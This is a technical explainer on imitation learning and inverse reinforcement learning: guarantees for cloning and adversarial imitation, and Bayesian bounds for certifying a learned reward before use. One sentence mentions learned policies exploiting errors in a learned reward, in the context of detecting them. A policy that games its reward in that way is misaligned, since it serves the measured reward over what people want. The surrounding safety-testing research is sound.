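Syed and Schapire's main objection is that the apprentice will do almost as well as the demonstrator, "but also almost as badly". In the earlier example, the couriers Ann and Ben each know only one of two shortcuts. A learner that matches Ann's totals takes one shortcut and loses 1, as she does.

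They avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows which features are good and which are bad. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the demonstrator, across all rewards with the right signs. If we pool Ann's and Ben's trips, each shortcut appears half the time. If the learner knows that neither shortcut is worse than the road and that together they are worth 2 more, taking both improves on the pooled average by exactly 1, however the 2 is divided between them. With Ann's data alone, the guaranteed improvement is zero, because the second shortcut might be no better than the road.

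In this example, a learner that knows shortcuts are good could have found the best route without any demonstrations. When good features conflict, such as speed and safety, knowing that both are good isn't enough to determine what to do.

### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation replaces the weighted features with a richer class of rewards R, often neural networks. It looks for the policy that solves

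min over π, max over r in R, of J(πᴱ; r) − J(π; r),

where J(π; r) is the return under reward r. The reward tries to tell the demonstrator and the learner apart, and the policy tries to close the difference. If the largest difference is small, so is the imitation gap under the true reward, provided that R contains it.

The final reward in this process mainly distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner's recent policies, which may explain why new policies trained on such rewards did so badly in the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues.

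Learning a reward requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes. In the worst case, the number of interactions this takes grows exponentially with the horizon H. The learner can avoid this exponential growth by starting its practice runs from states in the demonstrations, provided that an available policy can match the demonstrator. But Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, point out that existing algorithms that do this bring back error that grows quadratically with H.

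They also argue that no efficient inverse method can avoid compounding errors in every task. This rests on a theorem by Jia and colleagues that when the policies available to the learner don't include the demonstrator's, some tasks with H steps require on the order of 2^H queries to get within 1/4 of the optimum, even if the learner can ask for the demonstrator's Q-value of any action. For 30 steps, that is about a billion queries. The theorem rules out a general efficient guarantee, but it doesn't show how the loss grows in ordinary tasks.

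A condition on the learner's policies restores the guarantee. Take any policy and reward that could come up during training, and consider the states that the demonstrator visits. Let κ be the largest average amount by which the best available policy's improvement falls short of what a free choice of action in each state would achieve. For example, a robot that can't tell two junctions apart must turn the same way at both, even if the best turns differ. With unlimited demonstrations, the imitation gap is at most

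Hκ + H²η + H√(ln|R|/n),

where η is the error in optimising the policy and n is the number of reward updates. More computation can reduce η to 1/H, which makes the middle term linear, and more updates shrink the last term. No amount of computation reduces κ. If κ stays constant as tasks get longer, the whole bound is linear in H, but κ can be as large as H, and the bound is then quadratic.

The learner often can't match the demonstrator. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give the examples of a car whose sensors miss what a human driver sees and a humanoid robot whose joints don't move like a person's. They describe a tournament algorithm that compares every pair of available policies. Its imitation gap is at most 3/(1−γ) times the smallest total difference in occupancy between an available policy and the demonstrator, plus a term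 that shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data. If that difference is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 3, however much data there is. The algorithm serves as a proof of what the data allow, but it isn't practical because a million policies would require about 500 billion comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by using a modified objective that penalises large rewards and policies far from a reference policy. With N demonstrated trajectories and K practice episodes, their bound shrinks as 1/K + 1/N, even if the demonstrator randomises. Earlier general bounds for adversarial imitation shrink only as 1/√K + 1/√N.

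However, the bound applies to the penalised objective with fixed penalties, and a policy that is optimal for that objective can still have an imitation gap. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, the reference policy picks each with equal probability, and the policy penalty has weight 1. Even when the reward is known, the best penalised policy takes the worse action 27 per cent of the time. Smaller penalties bring the objective closer to ordinary imitation, but the full bound also depends on the size of the penalties.

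### Guarantees for every reward in a class

Some guarantees for tasks with a single decision, such as answering a question, hold for arbitrary demonstrations. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume only that the true reward belongs to a known finite class R. The demonstrator may choose among the many acceptable answers in any way.

Maximum likelihood, the rule behind cloning with the logarithmic loss, can fail here. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Only 0 is correct under one candidate reward, while both answers are correct under another. If all the demonstrations give 0, both rewards fit the data. On a new question, a maximum-likelihood learner that may use any policy consistent with either reward might answer 1, even though 0 is correct under both rewards.

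Joshi and colleagues' algorithm instead takes a weighted vote over the possible rewards. Every reward starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer accepted by rewards with the largest total weight. It then sees a demonstrated answer, but never finds out whether its own was right. It eliminates the rewards that reject the demonstrated answer, and doubles the weight of those that accept the demonstrated answer but reject the learner's.

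If all demonstrations are correct, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the weight eliminated at least offsets the weight added by doubling. The true reward is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total of |R|. With a million candidate rewards, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the surviving rewards could make nearly a million.

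With imperfect demonstrations, the algorithm changes the weights more gently, by a step size λ. For λ up to one half and every reward in the class,

learner's total loss ≤ (1 + 2λ) × demonstrator's total loss + log₂|R|/λ,

where both losses are relative to the best answers. Suppose the demonstrator loses 0.1 per question over 10,000 questions and there are a million candidate rewards. With the best step size, the learner loses at most 0.14 per question. The bound holds for any sequence of demonstrations, but the demonstrator's own loss always remains in it.

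The class also has to be small. A reward network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32 million) settings, so the bound for correct demonstrations would allow 32 million mistakes.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner given single answers from an arbitrary demonstrator needs on the order of 1/g² demonstrations to reach an imitation gap of g. In the paper's example, there are two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52 per cent of the time. A learner needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the more common answer with 95 per cent confidence. If it guesses instead, it is right half the time and falls 0.02 short of the demonstrator.

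Chakraborty and Ma show that if a learner may give two or more answers and only the best counts, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/g for any demonstrator. For a million rewards, g = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, their bound is about 7,000 demonstrations with two answers and 2,800 with ten. If the learner has to match the demonstrator under all million rewards at once, about 13,500 are enough. Giving several answers helps only if someone or something can pick out the best one afterwards.

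### Which standard does each guarantee use?

The table compares these guarantees with the one for optimising a learned reward.

| Method | Main assumptions | Dependence on the horizon | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with mistake rate p | Demonstrator never randomises | H²p | Demonstrator |
| Cloning from n trajectories | As above; one policy for all steps, and the candidates include the demonstrator's | H/n | Demonstrator |
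| DAgger | Demonstrator answers queries during training; a mistake costs at most u | uHp | Demonstrator |
| Feature matching | Reward is a weighted sum of known features | Linear in 1/(1−γ) for a fixed number of trajectories | Demonstrator |
| Feature matching with known signs | As above, and the learner knows which features are good | Linear in 1/(1−γ) for a fixed number of trajectories | Demonstrator plus any guaranteed improvement |
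| Adversarial imitation from demonstrated states | Class contains the true reward; policies fall short by at most κ | Linear if κ is constant, otherwise up to H² | Demonstrator |
| Weighted vote | Single decision; small class contains the true reward | None | Demonstrator |
| Optimising a learned reward | Every reward is within ε of the truth | 2Hε | Best policy |

The last column makes no difference if the demonstrator is optimal. Otherwise, the learner's policy loss is the demonstrator's own loss plus the imitation gap:

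J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − J(πᴱ)] + [J(πᴱ) − J(π̂)].

Suppose the demonstrator loses 10 over 100 steps. If the clone does at most 1.7 worse than the demonstrator, it loses at most 11.7, but even a perfect copy loses 10. Learning a reward gives a better guarantee than cloning if the reward's uniform error is below 0.058, but demonstrations alone rarely ensure an error that small.

Which approach does better in practice also depends on why the demonstrator is imperfect. In the example of the snack and the meal, a clone of the short-sighted person takes the snack 62 per cent of the time and loses 0.91 on average. The learner that mistook the person for a far-sighted one loses 1.47, because optimising the reward it learned leads it to take the snack every time.

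Now suppose the person is far-sighted but makes random slips, as the learner assumes, and takes the snack 19 per cent of the time. The clone repeats the slips and loses 0.27, while the reward learner recovers the meal's true value and loses nothing. A clone that always takes the person's most common action would also lose nothing here, but it would lose 1.47 with the short-sighted person.

Copying action frequencies is therefore safer when the demonstrator's biases are unknown and their performance is acceptable. It helps little when the demonstrator isn't good enough, or when the learner must act in a changed environment, where a reward may transfer even if a copied policy doesn't. A learner can also outperform its demonstrator if it is given rankings of the demonstrations or told which features are good, but the demonstrations themselves don't contain this information.

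## How can a learned reward be tested before use?

Nobody can calculate the 2ε/(1−γ) bound for a particular learned reward, because computing ε requires the true reward. Sample-complexity formulas avoid this problem by guaranteeing a small error given enough data, but they have to hold for every task and dataset the learner might meet, which can make them loose. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) applies one such formula, by Syed and Schapire, to grid tasks. With nine demonstrations, the formula gives an upper bound of 48 on the loss, although no policy in these tasks can lose more than 10.

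A more useful bound is based on the demonstrations the learner has. These make some rewards more plausible than others, and the learner can calculate how much its policy would lose under each plausible reward.

### A bound from sampled rewards

Brown and Niekum's method has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before any demonstrations, and a demonstrator model, usually the Boltzmann-rational one. Multiplying the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the recorded actions under it, and rescaling, gives the posterior.
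2. Draw N rewards from the posterior. There is usually no formula for this, so the learner uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability.
3. For each sampled reward, subtract the return of the policy under test from the best possible return.
4. Sort the N losses and take a high quantile, such as the 95 per cent quantile, with a correction for the limited number of samples.

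The policy under test can come from anywhere, so the method also works for a cloned or handwritten policy.

Suppose a robot at the junction plans to take the road. It knows the garden is worth 1 per step, and it considers every cave reward c from 0 to 5 equally likely. It assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and chooses between the road and the cliff path. The road returns 2, and trying the cliff path first returns 0.4c + 0.8. Taking the road therefore loses nothing if c is at most 3, and loses 0.4(c − 3) otherwise.

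Before any demonstrations, the 95 per cent quantile of this loss is 0.70. Each time the demonstrator takes the road, high cave rewards become less plausible. The quantile falls to 0.63 after one trip, 0.38 after three and 0.07 after five. After six it is zero, because the probability that c exceeds 3 is then only 4 per cent.

A robot that samples rewards has to estimate this quantile, and the estimate may be too low. If α is the quantile level, the number of samples below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα. To be 95 per cent sure of not underestimating the quantile, Brown and Niekum take the loss at position

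k = Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1−α)) − 0.5, rounded up.

For 100 samples and α = 0.95, the correction uses the 99th loss in ascending order. After five trips by road, this loss is typically about 0.33, well above the exact quantile of 0.07. With 10,000 samples, the correction uses the 9,536th loss, which is about 0.10. It needs at least 59 samples, because with fewer, even the largest loss has more than a 5 per cent chance of being below the quantile.

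### How tight and how reliable are these bounds?

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain and γ = 0.9. The learner inferred the value of each terrain from an optimal demonstrator. The table shows the average bound on the loss of a policy from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, and how often the bound held.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Bound held |
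|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99 per cent quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's formula | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

By Brown and Niekum's calculation, the formula needs 23,146 demonstrations to match the 95 per cent bound from a single one. (The version printed in their appendix gives about 11,800 for eight features, which is still a huge difference.)

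The comparison favours the sampling method, though, because the experimenters drew the true rewards at random from the same set over which the prior was uniform. The prior was therefore about as good as it could be. Syed and Schapire's formula holds for any reward in its class, including those to which a prior would give low probability.

A simulated driving task shows why it helps to use the recorded actions. Brown and Niekum tested three policies after one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. One policy drove safely and preferred the right lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Their 95 per cent bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which ranked the policies correctly.

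They compared this with a bound based only on feature totals. If the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, the bound is the largest difference between the demonstrator and the policy in any one feature's total, because the worst possible reward puts all its weight on that feature. The bound was 5.51 for the safe policy, 1.93 for the careless one and 4.11 for the one that tried to hit cars. The safe policy had the worst bound because it used the lanes differently from the demonstrator, and collisions take up less time than driving in a lane.

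Sampling rewards is slow because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each one it tries. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made sampling practical for Atari games by learning from comparisons between demonstrations. The method draws 100,000 rewards in five minutes on a laptop, and the resulting bounds can help detect policies that exploit errors in the learned reward.

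A good policy can fail this kind of test. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior, and in random grids its policies did only slightly worse than those from a more exact reference method. But the policy that was optimal under the true reward scored poorly under the posterior because it didn't avoid states with uncertain rewards. Its average return in the worst 10 per cent of cases was especially poor. A high bound may therefore mean only that the demonstrations aren't yet enough to show that the policy is safe.

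### When to stop asking for demonstrations

One of the three safety problems in Brown and Niekum's *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* is determining when a robot has enough demonstrations for a desired level of safety. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) use the bound as a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. After each demonstration, the robot updates the posterior, computes the best policy for the most probable reward and bounds that policy's loss. It asks for more demonstrations until the bound is within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot at the junction would stop asking after five trips if it used the exact quantile.

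Raw losses depend on the scale of the reward, so they use a normalised loss:

(best return − policy's return) / (best return − random policy's return).

A value of 0.3 means that the policy loses 30 per cent as much as one that acts at random.

In four simulated tasks, they compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. The other sets aside one of every few demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces all the actions in those set aside. They scored each rule by F1, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its policy is good enough and never before.

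In the two tasks with discrete states, the bound had an F1 score near 1 at every tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5, and it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the rule that sets some demonstrations aside. Waiting until the policy stopped changing took slightly fewer demonstrations, but its F1 score was much lower. A policy may stay the same only because several demonstrations in a row contain the same information.

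The F1 score gives equal weight to stopping too early and asking for an unnecessary demonstration, but stopping too early matters more for safety. In a small experiment with suboptimal demonstrations, the rate of wrongly declaring the demonstrations sufficient stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of them were suboptimal, then kept rising.

Eleven people also taught the robot in the two discrete tasks, with a tolerance of 0.3. On average, 14 per cent of their demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid and 8 per cent in the driving task. With the bound, the robot needed demonstrations in 22 and 25 per cent of states, compared with 45 to 69 per cent with the other rules. Participants rated the policies learned with the bound slightly higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

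Trinh and colleagues also tested a rule that stops when the robot is confident that it beats a known baseline policy by a set percentage. The percentage is meaningful only if the baseline's return is positive. The rule suits a robot that already has a safe policy, and its F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00.

Repeated checks add a risk that the sampling correction doesn't cover. If the prior and the demonstrator model are right, checking the exact posterior repeatedly adds no such risk. But each sampled bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being below the true quantile. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one such underestimate can reach 64 per cent. Because the robot stops at the first bound that is low enough, it may stop because of an underestimate. More samples make these underestimates smaller.

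### Choosing the next demonstration

The robot can also choose where to ask for help. In the discrete tasks, Trinh and colleagues let it request an action in the state with the highest bound on its loss, which reduced the number of states it needed by about 13 per cent. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can pick the wrong state, because the loss from a starting state may come from a much later decision, and a demonstration of that decision would be more informative.

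Their method instead requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about whether the current policy's actions are right, nearly right or wrong. It stops once the posterior probability of a loss above ε is at most δ. They prove that, until then, each query is expected to reveal at least a minimum amount of information, which limits the expected number of queries. This was the first such guarantee for a learner that chooses its queries and has a noisy demonstrator.

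The formula for the upper limit on the number of queries is also far too loose to use. For 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives about 1.5 trillion queries. In experiments on 10 × 10 grids with β = 4, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries.

### The worst loss over a set of rewards

All these bounds depend on a prior. A learner without a credible prior can instead calculate the most a policy could lose under any reward the learner considers possible. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call this the policy's maximum regret and look for the policy that minimises it.

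Suppose an optimal demonstrator takes the road, so the cave's value, c, could be anything from 0 to 3. Then someone builds the bridge, and the cave route returns 2c while the road still returns 2. Taking the road could lose up to 4, if c is 3, and taking the cave route could lose up to 2, if c is 0. A robot that takes the cave route two times in three loses at most 1.33 on average, whatever the value of c.

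Earlier work mostly used the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest guaranteed return. In this example, that policy is the road, which could lose 4. Regan and Boutilier prefer to minimise regret because a low return then counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

They also use the calculation to choose which questions to ask a person. At the bridge, the only question needed is whether the cave is worth at least 1. If it is, the cave route is best, and if not, the road is. Either answer reduces the maximum loss to zero, even though the cave's exact value remains unknown.

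The algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, then searches for the possible reward under which that policy loses most. It adds that reward to the list and repeats. The exact search is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. A faster approximation can underestimate the maximum loss, so it is useful for choosing questions but not for certifying a policy.

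The set of possible rewards also has to be bounded. If the cave's reward could be any negative number, the loss from taking the cave route could be arbitrarily large. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* notes that the feasible reward set is unbounded, so the worst loss can be infinite for every policy. Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 avoids this, but the choice of limits can affect which policy looks best.

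Even a bounded set of rewards may be too large to be informative. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that no policy can do well in the worst case if the set contains enough different rewards. In its example, one reward function gives reward only in the first of two states, and the other only in the second. The best worst-case policy alternates between the states and loses half the attainable reward under either function.

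Data can shrink the set of candidate rewards without a prior. Villin and colleagues construct an ellipsoidal confidence set that contains the true reward parameters with a stated probability, provided the assumed class of rewards includes the true one. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the demonstrations are informative and long in the others. In the two-lift example, demonstrations in the original building alone can't separate the rewards of the buttons from those of the rooms, so the ellipsoid extends without limit in one direction. The worst possible loss is small in the original building, but it becomes unlimited once someone swaps the lifts, unless the rewards are limited in some other way.

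Worst-case calculations can also guide learning. *Balancing Sample Efficiency and Suboptimality in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Damiani, Manganini et al., 2022) chooses the reward and discount factor together to limit the harm from the worst policy that a later learner with little data might adopt. Because the true reward is unknown, the paper measures harm by the distance from the demonstrator's policy. This method doesn't certify the policy's loss.

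*PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) trains a decision rule to maximise a certified lower bound on its value. It separately reports the rule's shortfall from the best certified value and its loss on the true objective, since a rule can do well on one and badly on the other. In a setting where the uncertainty didn't affect which policy was best, the method did about as well as the best standard methods, so certification did little to reduce performance.

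### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the cave is worth 5, but the demonstrator always takes the road because they wrongly believe the cliff path never works. After six trips, the robot's bound on the road's loss is zero, although the true loss is 0.8.

Brown and Niekum tested a milder error in the demonstrator model. Their demonstrator acted at random 20 per cent of the time, and they varied the value of β that the learner assumed. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were nearly always correct and tighter than the one from feature totals. With β = 50, the learner treated the random actions as deliberate, and its bounds were often too low. Overestimating a demonstrator's reliability is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it, because underestimating mainly loosens the bound. But the demonstrator's errors were random, and neither this test nor the one by Trinh and colleagues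 covers a consistent bias like the false belief about the cliff path.

The bound also fails if the prior excludes the true reward. If the robot had assumed that the cave was worth at most 3, every sampled loss would have been zero before the first demonstration. The prior also excludes the true reward when the demonstrator cares about something that isn't among the learner's features. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that even a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies. At the junction, such a prior gives the road a 60 per cent chance of being optimal before any data.

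Poor sampling is harder to notice. The correction assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk are similar. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded a short initial phase and kept every 20th step after it, which leaves about 495 samples. If these contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, even the largest sampled loss would fall below the true 95 per cent quantile 8 per cent of the time. A walk can also miss a separate group of plausible rewards. Starting several walks from different rewards can reveal this, because their results will disagree.

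The bound also depends on how repeated data is treated. Brown and Niekum remove duplicate state-action pairs so that common ones don't dominate. In the junction example, six trips by road would then count as one, and the bound would stay at 0.63 instead of falling to zero.

A changed environment is easier to handle if the learner knows about the change, because it can recompute the losses for the same sampled rewards. After six trips by road, the bound on the road's loss is zero in the original task but 3.7 with the bridge. A robot that doesn't know about the bridge will keep using the bound of zero.

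### What can a held-out trial expose?

A held-out trial can mean checking how well the learner predicts new demonstrations, or running the policy and scoring the results. The table shows which problems each test can reveal.

| Problem | New demonstrations of the same task | Scored runs of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong demonstrator model | Only if it predicts the actions badly | Yes, if the policy does badly |
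| True reward excluded | Only if the remaining rewards predict the actions badly | Yes, if the score includes what the learner left out |
| Poor posterior sampling | Rarely | Only if the policy is also bad |
| Changed environment | No | Only in the new environment |

New demonstrations can even support a wrong reward. In the example of the snack and the meal, the learner's wrong model predicts the short-sighted person's choices exactly, so only demonstrations with the meal at a different distance would reveal the mistake.

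Scoring a policy's runs doesn't depend on a model of the demonstrator, but it does require independent evidence of what people want. If 59 runs produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the policy fails less than 5 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent at the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Simulation may be the only practical way to test for a risk that rare, but simulated runs can't reveal errors in the simulator.

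Runs without failures also don't measure policy loss, since a better policy might exist. At the junction with a cave worth 5, the robot that takes the road reaches the garden and earns 2 every time. The loss of 0.8 shows up only if someone also tries the cliff path and compares the average returns.
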